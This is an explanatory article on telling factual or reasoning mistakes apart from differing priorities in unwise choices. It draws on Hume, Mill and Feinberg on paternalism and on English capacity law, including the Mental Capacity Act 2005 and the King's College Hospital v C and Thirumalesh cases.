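# Mistakes and priorities in unwise choices

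## What is the difference between a mistake and a difference of priorities?

An unwise choice is one that most informed observers think is bad for the person who makes it. Common examples are refusing a life-saving operation, smoking, and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Calling a choice unwise does not specify what is bad about it. The person may have the facts wrong, or may have drawn a conclusion the facts do not support. Or the person may know and understand everything the observers do but care about different things.

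The difference matters because it affects what other people can usefully do. A doctor can correct a false belief about an operation by giving the right figure, but figures can't settle whether a longer life is worth a permanent disability. Philosophers have drawn some version of this distinction since at least the eighteenth century, and it is central to arguments about paternalism, which is interference with people against their will and for their own good. It also matters in law. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 of England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Herissone-Kelly (2010), in *Capacity and Consent in England and Wales*, describes this rule as a check on paternalism.

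Any deliberate choice combines beliefs, inferences and priorities. Beliefs concern how things are and what will happen. Inferences lead from those beliefs, and from what the person wants, to a conclusion about what to do. A priority is something a person cares about, together with how much it matters to them compared with other things. A false belief is a mistake of fact, and a conclusion that does not follow from what the person believes and wants is a mistake of inference. It is much less clear what would make a priority mistaken. For example, someone who would rather die than lose a leg need not have any false beliefs about what losing it would involve.

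### Three patients who refuse an operation

Suppose that three patients have the same illness and a surgeon offers each of them the same operation. It gives a 90% chance of life with a disability and a 10% chance of death. To compare the options, put them on a scale where death is 0 and life in full health is 1. All three patients rate life without treatment at 0.5. (One way to read that number is that they would be indifferent between untreated life and a coin toss between full health and death.) Write *u* for the value a patient places on life with the disability. The worth of the operation is then the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

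0.9 × *u* + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9*u*

A patient who weighs things this way should accept if 0.9*u* is more than 0.5, which means if *u* is above about 0.56.

Patient A rates life with the disability at 0.8 but believes only half of patients survive the operation. A therefore values the operation at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is less than 0.5, and refuses it. The refusal rests on an error of fact, because the operation is worth 0.72 at the true odds.

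Patient B also has a *u* of 0.8 and knows the 90% figure. But B has heard that the surgeon's last nine patients all lived, and reasons that since one in ten dies, the next one must. This is a version of the gambler's fallacy, which Oppenheimer and Monin (2009) define in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy* as the belief that a streak is more likely to end than chance would dictate. B is right that ten survivals in a row would be unusual, since the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. But nine of them have already happened, and if one patient's outcome has no effect on another's, B's own chance of survival is still 90%. B's information was true, so the mistake is in B's reasoning.

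Patient C knows the odds, reasons well, and rates life with the disability at 0.4. The operation is worth 0.36 to C, who refuses.

| Patient | Value of life with the disability (*u*) | Survival odds the patient acts on | Apparent worth of the operation | Worth at the true odds | Choice after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.72 | Accepts |
| B | 0.8 | 0% | 0 | 0.72 | Accepts |
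| C | 0.4 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 | Refuses |

These refusals look the same from the outside. A surgeon who would personally rate the disability at 0.8 will think that each patient is giving up something worth 0.72 for something worth 0.5. This is true of A and B, but not of C, because C does not rate the disability at 0.8.

A and B also need different kinds of help. A needs the right figure, while B already has it and needs someone to explain why the streak is irrelevant. There is nothing to explain to C, because even certain survival with the disability would be worth only 0.40 to C, which is less than life without treatment.

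### The correction test

The example suggests asking whether the person would choose differently without the mistake. To test this, we keep the person's priorities fixed, replace the false belief with a true one or the faulty step with a sound one, and work out the choice again. If the choice changes, it depended on the mistake; otherwise, the mistake didn't produce it.

After finding a mistake, we therefore still have to check whether correcting it would change the choice. Imagine a fourth patient with C's priorities and A's false belief. The operation seems worth 0.20 to this patient. Correcting the belief raises that to 0.36, but the patient still refuses. Someone who shares A's priorities will accept the operation as long as they think the chance of survival is above 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8), so a smaller error, such as believing it is 70%, would not change their choice. A mistake can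 also cause a choice that nobody thinks to question. A patient with a *u* of 0.52 who believes that survival is 99% certain will accept, because the operation seems worth about 0.51. At the true odds it is worth 0.47, so the patient would refuse.

The test is what the person would choose without the mistake, not whether they will listen to a correction. If A distrusts doctors and keeps believing the 50% figure, A's refusal still depends on a false belief.

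The test can be hard to apply. C's rating of 0.4 looks like a pure priority only because the example assumes that C has a fair idea of what living with the disability would be like. In practice, such a rating depends partly on predictions, some of which may be wrong. Illness can also change what a person cares about, and then it is unclear which priorities to hold fixed.

### Hume on what reason can correct

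The classic source for this distinction is the second book of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacks the traditional view that reason and passion compete to control a person's conduct. "Passion" is his word for desires, aversions and emotions of every strength. Hume argues that people use reason to find out what is true, either about abstract relations (as in mathematics) or about causes and effects, but that learning that one thing causes another will not move anyone who is indifferent to both. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without some such desire the total would have no influence on him. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

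Hume argues that passions cannot be mistaken because, unlike beliefs, they do not represent anything, so they cannot be false. Being angry, he says, no more refers to some further object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He allows that people loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the person picks means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he insists, the fault is in the judgment and not in the passion. Otherwise, he finds no preference contrary to reason, even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, or preferring what one admits to be one's own lesser good.

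The same pages contain an early form of the correction test. Hume may want a piece of fruit because he thinks it will taste excellent, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Feelings don't always follow beliefs this way, since people can know that a spider is harmless and stay terrified of it. The example still shows the kind of desire the test is meant to pick out, one that depends on a belief and loses its point when the belief goes.

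Hume also explains why observers so often treat a priority as a mistake. Some passions are calm, meaning that they produce little felt disturbance, so people take them for conclusions of reason. One of his examples is the love of life. A surgeon who finds C irrational may be making this error, because the surgeon's own attachment to a longer life is quiet, widely shared, and feels like part of the medical facts.

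Many philosophers reject Hume's strong claim and think that some priorities are themselves mistaken. But separating A and B from C requires only that correcting someone's beliefs and inferences is different from changing what they care about, which can be true even if Hume's strong claim is false.

### Means and ends

People often describe the distinction as one between disagreeing about means and disagreeing about ends. A and the surgeon disagree about means, since they want the same things to the same degree but differ on whether the operation is a good way to get them. The disagreement between C and the surgeon is about ends, because they agree on every fact about the operation but not on what is worth having.

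The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with two people who jump out of a window. One believes he will float gently to the ground, and the other believes it is important to be spontaneous. What the encyclopedia calls a "weak" paternalist would interfere only when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, and so would restrain only the first jumper. A "strong" paternalist thinks that ends can also be mistaken or irrational, and may restrain both.

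People with different ends seldom disagree about whether something is worth wanting at all. C wants to live, and A would prefer not to be disabled. They differ in how much of one thing they would give up for another, so the definition of a priority has to include how much a thing counts. Observers can also easily mistake part of a person's end for a bad choice of means. A mountaineer who turns down a helicopter ride to the summit has not overlooked a more efficient route, because getting there on foot is part of the end.

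### Mill's unsafe bridge

Finding a mistake does not settle what other people may do about it. Mill (1859), in *On Liberty*, holds that when a person's conduct affects nobody else's interests, others may advise, instruct and persuade him, or keep their distance, but may not use force. He then considers someone about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty". Mill argues that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and this man does not desire to fall into the river. In effect, the passer-by applies the correction test by acting on the choice the man would presumably make if he had the information.

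The permission applies only where the harm is certain. Where there is only a danger, Mill thinks that nobody but the man himself can judge whether his motive is strong enough to justify the risk, and that other people should warn him and then leave him alone. He makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect. Drawing the line here makes sense because, if the bridge is sure to collapse, the only priority that matters is staying out of the river, which almost everybody shares. If the bridge might hold, whether he should cross also depends on what is on the far bank and how badly he wants to reach it, which strangers have no way to check.

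Mill reasons the same way about the sale of poisons. The law may require a warning label, because no buyer can want to be unaware that the contents are poisonous. The label can prevent a mistake without interfering with the buyer's priorities. But the law should not require a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would obstruct people who want the substance for legitimate purposes.

### Soft paternalism

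The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's example into a general principle. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) defends soft paternalism, the view that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows the state to protect competent adults from choices that are fully voluntary. At the bridge, both views would permit someone to hold back a man who could not understand the warning. If he understands it and still wants to cross, only hard paternalism would permit holding him back.

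A mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary. In one of Feinberg's examples, a man sprinkles arsenic on his eggs in the belief that it is salt, so he does not choose to poison himself. Similarly, Patient A chose to avoid an even chance of death, but never chose to turn down a nine-in-ten chance of survival. Other things can also make a choice less than voluntary. Alongside errors of fact and reasoning, Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* lists coercion, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, and a lack of careful consideration. So soft paternalism covers A and B, but also a patient who refuses the operation because a relative has threatened them, even though that patient may have made no mistake.

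For Feinberg, whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on the person's priorities. The factors are how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to achieve their goal, how important that goal is to them, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. Feinberg calls the importance of the goal "the intimately personal factor" and thinks outsiders can assess the others far more objectively. In the case of the operation, this division seems a little too sharp, because the seriousness of a disability depends a good deal on who has to live with it. Still, the list shows why a soft paternalist may check a patient's estimate of the odds but should not correct their *u*.

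Feinberg tests the principle on an imaginary Mr Roe, who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe insists the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and Feinberg would let the state back the doctor. If Roe accepts that it may harm him but says the pleasure is worth it, Feinberg would leave him free to take it, at least where the risks resemble those of smoking. He regards this case as the test that separates liberals from paternalists. He also considers a Roe who says he wants the harm itself. That wish is odd enough to justify asking whether something is wrong with him, but it would be circular to conclude that he is ill or otherwise incapacitated without independent evidence.

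Not everyone agrees that a factual mistake is enough to justify force. In earlier work that Feinberg discusses, Arneson argued that people have a right to make their own mistakes, so nobody may stop a man who ignores a clear warning sign on the bridge. Feinberg replies that a man who reads the sign, decides that it is a lie and walks on has still not chosen to fall. But he accepts that people may act on their own beliefs where the facts are in real dispute. A biochemist whose own experiments contradict the official finding on a drug may act on them, and an inventor may test a new set of wings even though most of his colleagues expect him to die. On this view, the person who intervenes must come close to knowing that the other is mistaken. This condition is hard to meet in medicine, where survival rates are estimates. If the 90% figure came from ten operations with nine survivors, it would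 not rule out a true rate below 62.5%, where A's refusal starts to make sense.

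## How does capacity law treat a choice that others think unwise?

English law interferes less readily than Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow. A doctor who wants to override a patient's refusal of treatment must normally show that the patient lacks capacity, which is the legal status of being able to make a particular decision at a particular time. It is not enough to show that the refusal is unwise or that it rests on a mistake.

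### The test in the Mental Capacity Act

The test is in the first three sections of the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act presumes that every adult has capacity. Anyone who claims that a person lacks it must prove this on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). They must also have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide. Because capacity is specific to the decision, someone with dementia may be able to choose where to live but not how to invest their savings.

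Under section 1(4), nobody may infer that a person is unable to decide "merely" because they made an unwise decision. The word "merely" leaves some room for further inquiry. Under the Act's official Code of Practice, published in 2007, repeated unwise decisions that put someone at serious risk, or a single decision that is badly out of character, are a reason to look more closely. The assessor must still find an inability to decide, and the unwise decision doesn't count as one.

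Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in reaching the decision, or communicate the decision. This is usually called the functional test, and in some respects it is undemanding. A simple explanation, or one with pictures, is enough if the person can understand it, and remembering the information for a short time can be enough. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The most disputed requirement is "use or weigh", which Mr Justice Hedley described in one early case as the ability to see the various parts of an argument and relate them to one another.

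Under section 2, a person lacks capacity only if they are unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance, even a temporary one, in how their mind or brain works. An illness that merely makes the decision harder does not meet this test. In *PC v City of York Council*, a case about a woman who wanted to live with her husband again after his release, Lord Justice McFarlane stressed the words "because of" in the section. Courts should first ask whether the person is unable to decide, and then whether an impairment is the reason. He warned that starting with the diagnosis makes it too easy to accept a looser connection between the two.

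The law treats people very differently depending on whether they have capacity, an approach that Auckland (2024) calls a "cliff edge" in *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity*. A person with capacity can refuse any treatment, even if the refusal will kill them, and a doctor who treats them anyway commits a battery. If a person lacks capacity, somebody else decides in their best interests. There are two main exceptions. The Mental Health Act 1983 allows doctors to treat some detained patients for a mental disorder without their consent, whether or not they have capacity. The High Court can also protect vulnerable adults who have capacity under the 2005 Act but are being coerced or unduly influenced.

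### Where the rule on unwise decisions comes from

The rule is older than the Act. In *Re T*, a Court of Appeal case reported in 1993, Lord Donaldson said that an adult patient with no mental incapacity has an absolute right to accept or refuse treatment, whether the reasons for the choice are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The patient had refused a blood transfusion, but the court held that her refusal did not bind her doctors, because of her medical condition, her mother's influence and misinformation about the alternatives. So a refusal may not bind doctors if it rests on a mistake that other people helped to cause.

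In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended a functional test of capacity in its report *Mental Incapacity* (number 231). The main alternatives were to judge capacity by a person's diagnosis or by the content of their decision. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C*, the High Court judge MacDonald (2015) cites paragraph 3.4 of the report when he argues that judging capacity by the decision risks penalising individuality and demanding conformity, in a society that tolerates a range of views about refusing life-saving treatment.

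Parliament considered a weaker rule but did not pass it. Coggon and Kong (2021), in *From Best Interests to Better Interests?*, describe the debates on the bill, in which the minister David Lammy said that people with impaired capacity should have the chance to express their individuality like everyone else. Lord Brennan proposed an amendment that would have made a decision invalid if the doctor or the court thought it "wholly irrational", or if it went against the public interest in preserving life and preventing suicide. If Parliament had passed the amendment, the patient whose case MacDonald decided ten years later would almost certainly have lost.

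### King's College Hospital v C

The judgment calls this patient C. She is not the Patient C of the operation example, although the judge came to see her in much the same way. She was 49 when doctors diagnosed breast cancer in December 2014. Over the next year she was treated for it, and then lost a long relationship, her business and her home. In September 2015 she attempted suicide. She survived with liver and kidney damage and needed dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, for four hours three times a week.

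By November her liver was recovering but her kidneys were not. Dr L, a liver consultant, put their chance of recovery at 85 to 95%. Dr S, a kidney specialist, also thought they would most likely recover, but he noted that recovery usually comes within four to six weeks, and nearly nine had passed. Dr L thought that if C's kidneys had not recovered after three months, the chance that they would do so later was below 20%, and she would need long-term treatment. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. To dialyse her by force, doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness for each session.

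C refused to continue the treatment, which she found painful and exhausting. She feared spending the rest of her life on dialysis, did not want to be old or poor, and still wanted to die. Her daughters believed that she had capacity. One told the court that C had always built her life around looks, men, possessions and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. The daughter explained that recovery, for C, meant getting back that life as well as the use of her kidneys, and that C thought she was too old for that.

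The hospital asked the court to declare that C lacked capacity. The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the information and communicate a decision, so the dispute was over whether she could use and weigh her prognosis. Two psychiatrists thought she could not. Dr R described her thinking as rigid and "black and white", and said she had decided that she would never get better and would not listen to her doctors' reassurance. Professor P thought that she was unable to imagine a future in which she recovered, and attributed this to a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist, Dr Stevens, thought that she did have capacity. His report didn't explain how he reached that view, so MacDonald relied on it mainly for what C had told him.

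MacDonald ruled that the hospital had not proved its case. He applied the principle, set out in paragraph 38 of the judgment, that a person who is able to use and weigh a piece of information may decide how much weight to give it, including none. In paragraphs 86 to 88 he warned against confusing that choice with an inability to weigh. He found that C knew her prognosis was good and gave it no weight against other things that mattered more to her. He accepted in paragraph 97 that one could call her decision unwise, and that it would alarm and possibly horrify many people, but he held that none of this was evidence of incapacity. He added that her doctors were free to keep trying to persuade her.

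### The same remarks, read two ways

The psychiatrists and the judge disagreed partly about what C's own words showed. On 9 November Dr R asked her to imagine herself back on her feet and out of pain. She replied that doctors had told her this before "and I am still here". Dr R took this as a sign that she could not contemplate recovering, but MacDonald counted it among the evidence that she had understood the prognosis and weighed it against the prospect of months more treatment. A few days earlier she had told Dr R that she had never really wanted dialysis, had had enough of it, and knew she would die without it. Dr R called her refusal "unexplained and seemingly irrational", but MacDonald quoted the same conversation as an example of her reasoning.

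On 10 November C told Dr R that there was only "a tiny sliver of hope" that she would get better. The same day she told Dr Stevens, "I know that I could get better", but said that she didn't want it. Neither remark is ideal evidence, because C had taken an opiate painkiller about two hours before speaking to Dr Stevens, and one of her daughters said that C answered professionals differently depending on whether she thought they were on her side. The daughter said C did not think Dr R was.

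The hospital's argument also wrongly assumed that doctors had consistently given C good news. According to the medical records, one doctor told her on 2 November that nobody could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be. The next day another said that she could "be out with a drink in your hand by Christmas". Two days later, Dr S told her that there was still no sign of recovery and that the outlook was uncertain. Expecting the worst after hearing all this is pessimistic, but it does not amount to a fixed false belief.

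To apply the correction test from the operation example, we need to know whether C would have refused even if she had fully believed the good prognosis. A representative of the Official Solicitor, who acts for people who may be unable to conduct their own case, asked her whether she would make the same decision if she knew that she was going to get better, and she said yes. If that was true, her beliefs about her kidneys did not produce the refusal. But people are not always right about what they would do, and the prognosis seems to have mattered to her at other times. In September she had been hopeful of recovery, and had said that she would not wish to live if she needed dialysis permanently. On 3 November, after the remark about Christmas, she agreed to "give it a go" before changing her mind a short time later.

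The hospital failed to prove that C lacked capacity, but it is less clear that she was making no mistake. MacDonald could decide the case without settling whether she was, because the burden of proof was on the hospital. He also doubted that the hospital could have proved the last part of the test. Everyone accepted that C had some impairment, but neither Dr R nor Professor P was confident that a personality disorder, rather than simple stubbornness, explained how she thought about her prognosis. MacDonald described the case as finely balanced. Some critics argue that a choice as harmful as C's should not count, however well she reasoned.

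### Why the law also protects ordinary mistakes

The Act distinguishes people who are able to make a decision from people who are unable to make it because of an impairment. Both groups have priorities and can make mistakes, so the case does not show that the Act protects priorities and lets other people override mistakes. This is probably the point that readers of the Act most often miss.

Patient A refused the operation, believing that only half of patients survive it. Suppose A has no impairment and got the figure from a friend. The surgeon should give A the right figure and explain where it comes from. But if A could follow the explanation and still trusts the friend more, A has capacity and the refusal stands. The same goes for Patient B, who thinks that nine survivors in a row make the tenth patient's death certain. Plenty of healthy people reason badly about probability, and under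 the Act they keep the right to decide for themselves.

| | No inability caused by an impairment | Inability caused by an impairment |
|---|---|---|
| **Mistake** | Capacity: the choice stands, though others may inform and persuade. Example: Patient A, who trusts a friend's figure | No capacity: others decide in the person's best interests. Example: a delirious patient who cannot take in the survival odds |
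| **Priority** | Capacity: the choice stands. Example: C, as the judge saw her | **Disputed.** Example: a patient with anorexia who knows she may die but cares more about staying thin |

The bottom right-hand cell is disputed because it is unclear whether anyone belongs in it. If an illness has only changed what the patient cares about, she may still be able to use and weigh the information, and under the principle in paragraph 38 she decides how much weight to give it. But if the illness has fixed the weights so firmly that nothing she could learn would make any difference, it would be reasonable to call that an inability to weigh. The top row also has a difficult boundary, because a patient may understand what the doctors say and not believe it. In the *Thirumalesh* case in 2024, the Court of Appeal had to decide what such disbelief shows about capacity.

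The law and soft paternalism differ in the top left-hand cell. Soft paternalism would in principle let the state intervene to help Patient A, but the Act gives it no power to do so. The practical case for the stricter rule is that doctors are sometimes wrong about the facts, and a power to override every patient who disagreed with them about a survival rate would be very broad. But under this rule, some people will die because of errors they would have been glad to see corrected.

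### Best interests

Section 1(5) of the Act requires that anything done for a person who lacks capacity be in their best interests. Section 4 requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence them if they had capacity. It does not define best interests or rank these factors. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, the test is not "substituted judgment", which means deciding as the person would have wanted. A best-interests decision can therefore override the person's priorities, which the correction test leaves as they are.

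Coggon and Kong argue that the principles in sections 1(4) and 1(5) are irreconcilable. Section 1(4) treats unwise decisions as a normal part of running one's own life, but judges applying section 1(5) have often treated wisdom as the standard to meet. In *Re P*, which concerned a man's will, Mr Justice Lewison doubted that a third party could properly make a knowingly unwise decision just because the person would have made it. In *Re M*, the court accepted that a woman in a minimally conscious state had clearly said she would not want treatment in such circumstances. Mr Justice Baker still ordered treatment to continue. He suggested that only a formal advance decision would have settled the matter, although her brain damage occurred four years before the Act's rules on advance decisions came into force.

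Coggon and Kong think the same standard also influences assessments of capacity. C's case offers a plausible example, in which Dr R was looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position" and MacDonald was concerned that this set the test too high. Coggon and Kong do not think there is an easy fix. If judges applied the tolerance of section 1(4) to best interests decisions, they would largely have to do whatever the person wanted, and could struggle when the person's wishes are dangerous or contradictory. If they keep wisdom as the standard, the decision-maker's own values may decide the case, which ministers had told Parliament the Act would prevent.

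The best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that section 1(4) limits what can count as proof that someone is unable to make a decision, while section 1(5) applies only after that inability has been proved by other means. The Act can therefore let people take foolish risks with their own money while forbidding others to take them on their behalf. As Coggon and Kong themselves point out, the Act also does not require a best-interests decision to look wise to everyone else. In the Supreme Court case *Aintree v James*, Lady Hale told decision-makers to try to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. Later, in *Briggs v Briggs*, Mr Justice Charles described the choice of a patient with capacity as that patient's own conclusion about their best interests. If that is right, a decision that most observers think unwise can be in someone's best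 interests when it reflects what they care about.

This reply answers the charge of contradiction, because the conflict comes from how some judges have applied the Act, not from its wording. It does less to answer the complaint that results are unpredictable. Section 4 leaves the weighing to each decision-maker, so if C had lacked capacity, one judge might have given great weight to her wish for a life that sparkled and another very little.

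### Ireland and the United States

Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, most of which came into force in 2023, has a similar functional test and its own rule on unwise decisions. But it does not require an inability to come from an impairment of the mind or brain, so a person with no diagnosis could fail the test. This removes a protection that might have helped C if the judge had found her unable to weigh her prognosis. The Irish Act also does not use best interests as its governing standard. Those who act for a person must instead give effect to the person's will and preferences as far as practicable, which avoids much of the tension that Coggon and Kong describe.

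Many American clinicians use a model that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed in the 1980s. It assesses four abilities: communicating a choice, understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, and reasoning with it. English law has no separate test of appreciation, so assessors must treat doubts about it as doubts about understanding or about using and weighing information. Dr R's worry was largely about appreciation, since C could repeat what her doctors predicted but sometimes seemed to think that it would not happen to her. Under the American model he could have raised this directly. The result might have been the same, because MacDonald found that C did acknowledge her prognosis, but her right to give the prognosis no weight would not have been enough to resolve Dr R's doubt.

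### The Code of Practice in 2026

Professionals in England and Wales must have regard to the Code of Practice when they assess capacity, and the main Code still dates from 2007. The UK government consulted on a replacement in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025 it announced a new consultation, mainly about safeguards for people whose care deprives them of their liberty, and said the responses would inform a final Code to be laid before Parliament. In a written parliamentary answer, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the minister Levitt (2025) said the consultation would take place in 2026.

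No revised Code appears to have replaced the 2007 version by early October 2026. *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes the scope and timing of the new Code as unclear. In June 2026 the Supreme Court changed the definition of deprivation of liberty. However, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, told providers in *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) that the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act had not changed. Where later court rulings conflict with the 2007 Code, professionals should follow the rulings.

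## When does a false belief mean that a person cannot decide?

Patient A trusts a friend's survival figure over the surgeon's, but keeps the right to refuse the operation because A can follow the surgeon's explanation and has no impairment. In 2007 an English judge said that nobody can use or weigh information, such as the surgeon's figure, that they think is wrong. Other judges followed him until 2024, when the Court of Appeal rejected that view in the case of a teenager who did not believe that she was dying.

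### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

Sudiksha Thirumalesh had a rare inherited disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. It gets steadily worse and has no known cure. According to the Court of Appeal's *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024), the disease had damaged her sight, hearing, muscles, bones, kidneys and lungs, but she still attended a mainstream school and was studying for her A levels. In August 2022 she went into intensive care in Birmingham with pneumonia and Covid, and she never came off the ventilator. She needed a feeding tube and dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could talk through a voice box.

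By March 2023 her doctors wanted to move to palliative care and limit her dialysis, which was distressing and put her at risk of a cardiac arrest. Sudiksha wanted to travel to the United States or Canada for an experimental treatment with nucleosides, which are building blocks of DNA. In May a judge approved a treatment plan that reflected many of her wishes. Then in July she stopped breathing twice in four days, and the hospital trust asked the Court of Protection for permission to end her dialysis and not to resuscitate her after another major arrest. Her doctors said she had no chance of recovery and a one in four chance of living until the autumn, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Woman with mitochondrial disorder lacks capacity to decide to continue life support*.

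Sudiksha, who was 19, knew that her disease was progressive and that she might one day die of it. But she did not believe that she had only days or weeks left. She had outlived her doctors' predictions before, and she blamed her breathing problems on the after-effects of Covid. She told a psychiatrist that she wanted to "die trying to live".

### The ruling in 2023

Two psychiatrists gave evidence about Sudiksha's capacity. Dr Bagchi thought she had it. Dr Mynors-Wallis at first thought she did not, but she had refused to speak to him, so he had relied on her age and on research into long stays in intensive care. He changed his mind after meeting her. By the hearing on 7 August, only the trust was arguing that she lacked capacity. Her lead consultant could find no psychological disturbance or brain damage, but he thought she must be deluded because she could not contemplate her own death.

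Mrs Justice Roberts ruled for the trust. In her view, people can understand, use and weigh information only if they believe it is reliable and true. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?* quotes her reasoning at length. She said that courts should be slower to find incapacity where the facts are less certain, and that hoping to survive despite medical advice does not by itself remove capacity. But she thought the evidence about Sudiksha's disease was clear. She also found that Sudiksha had not taken into account that nobody had made her a concrete, funded offer of the experimental treatment.

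The Act also requires an impairment, and everyone agreed that Sudiksha had no recognised psychiatric or psychological illness. Roberts still found an impairment in the combined effect of a year of painful treatment, the deaths of other patients around Sudiksha, her fear of dying and her refusal to consider the alternative. The Official Solicitor, who represented Sudiksha, objected that this was circular, because the trust was using the same disbelief to prove both the inability to decide and the impairment behind it. Roberts replied that she was also relying on signs of trauma, such as Sudiksha's acute distress and constant need for her mother. That partly answers the objection, but fear and distress are common in intensive care, and the two psychiatrists who had met Sudiksha did not think they amounted to an impairment.

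Sudiksha died on 12 September 2023, before any court had decided what treatment was in her best interests. Her parents appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case although the result could no longer affect her.

### How "may" became "must"

The idea that capacity requires belief goes back to *Re C*, a case from the early 1990s about a man with paranoid schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. Mr Justice Thorpe divided decision-making into taking in the information, believing it, and weighing it. In 1997 the Court of Appeal heard *Re MB*, in which a woman refused the anaesthetic for a caesarean because she was terrified of needles. Lady Justice Butler-Sloss said that if a phobia stifles a patient's belief in what doctors tell her, her decision may not be a true one, but she did not make belief a separate requirement.

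In *Re MM*, decided in 2007, Mr Justice Munby cited that passage to support a stronger rule, which treated disbelief as proof of incapacity rather than a possible sign of it. He said that someone who does not believe a piece of information does not "in truth" understand it, and cannot use or weigh it either. Later judges applied his rule to the Mental Capacity Act, and Roberts followed them, although the words "believe" and "belief" do not appear in the Act's functional test.

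Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who acted for the charity Mind in the appeal, describes how the court rejected the rule that a patient must believe the information. During the hearing, the trust's own barrister read the earlier cases with the judges, noticed the word "may", and stopped arguing for the rule. Lady Justice King, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that a lack of belief may show that someone cannot understand or weigh information, but need not. She added that a belief requirement is redundant if it means the same as the words of the Act, and wrong in law if it means anything else.

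Munby's rule was also a poor account of understanding. A juror can understand an alibi in every detail and still think it is a lie, and she could hardly judge it to be a lie without understanding it. His point about weighing is better, since a figure that someone is certain is false will not influence what they do. But people often give some weight to a warning they doubt, and they can usually say what they would do if it were true. If a patient cannot even consider that the warning might be true, their disbelief is good evidence that they cannot decide.

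Roberts's second error was in how she dealt with the psychiatrists. A judge may disagree even with unanimous experts, but must fully explain why. Roberts had largely adopted Dr Mynors-Wallis's first report without explaining why she preferred it to the one he wrote after meeting Sudiksha. King said it would take "a great deal" to displace the presumption of capacity in a fully conscious 19-year-old with no identifiable mental illness or loss of brain function, however unwise her choice seemed.

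The Court of Appeal set aside the finding of incapacity, so the law presumes that Sudiksha had capacity until her death. The court did not decide whether she would have passed the functional test on the correct approach. It also confirmed that a judge can find an impairment without a formal diagnosis, so a court with better evidence could still find that a future patient in her position lacks capacity.

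### Insight, and consequences nobody mentioned

Doctors often say that a patient lacks insight, meaning roughly that the patient does not recognise their illness or its effects. In the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), usually known as *CT v Lambeth*, Mrs Justice Theis applied the reasoning of *Thirumalesh* to insight. CT was a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury, epilepsy and a long history of drinking, drug use and sleeping rough. He was in hospital, and professionals disagreed about whether he could decide where to live and what care to accept. Of the nine assessments before the first judge, five (all by doctors) found that he lacked capacity, three found that he had it, and in one the assessors disagreed.

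The first judge included CT's own mental impairments in the information that CT had to understand and weigh, and found that he could not weigh them. Theis held that this was circular. In effect, the first judge had found that CT's impairments stopped him from weighing those same impairments. By that reasoning, almost anyone with a mental impairment could fail the test. The first judge also failed to separate the inability to decide from its cause, when courts must consider the inability first and then the cause. A lack of insight can still matter, but the assessor must record what the term means in that case and how the lack of insight affects the person's ability to decide. CT had in fact told one assessor that he could no longer live on the street because he couldn't do anything without help. Theis sent the question of his capacity back to the first judge.

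The Court of Protection's *London Borough of Camden v BW & Anor (Capacity Decisions; Reasons)* (2026) had the opposite result. BW was a 27-year-old autistic woman in supported accommodation who had assaulted staff, been exploited by men, and spent time in prison and psychiatric hospitals. An antipsychotic injection had made her calmer. When the psychiatrist Dr Sheehan asked her what could happen without it, she wrote that she got angry and sometimes hit people, that this could lead to prison or a "mental hospital", and that she did not want that. She also wrote that the drug had stopped her periods, which mattered because she hoped to have a child. Dr Sheehan concluded that she had capacity to decide about the drug and whether her sister should receive information on her care.

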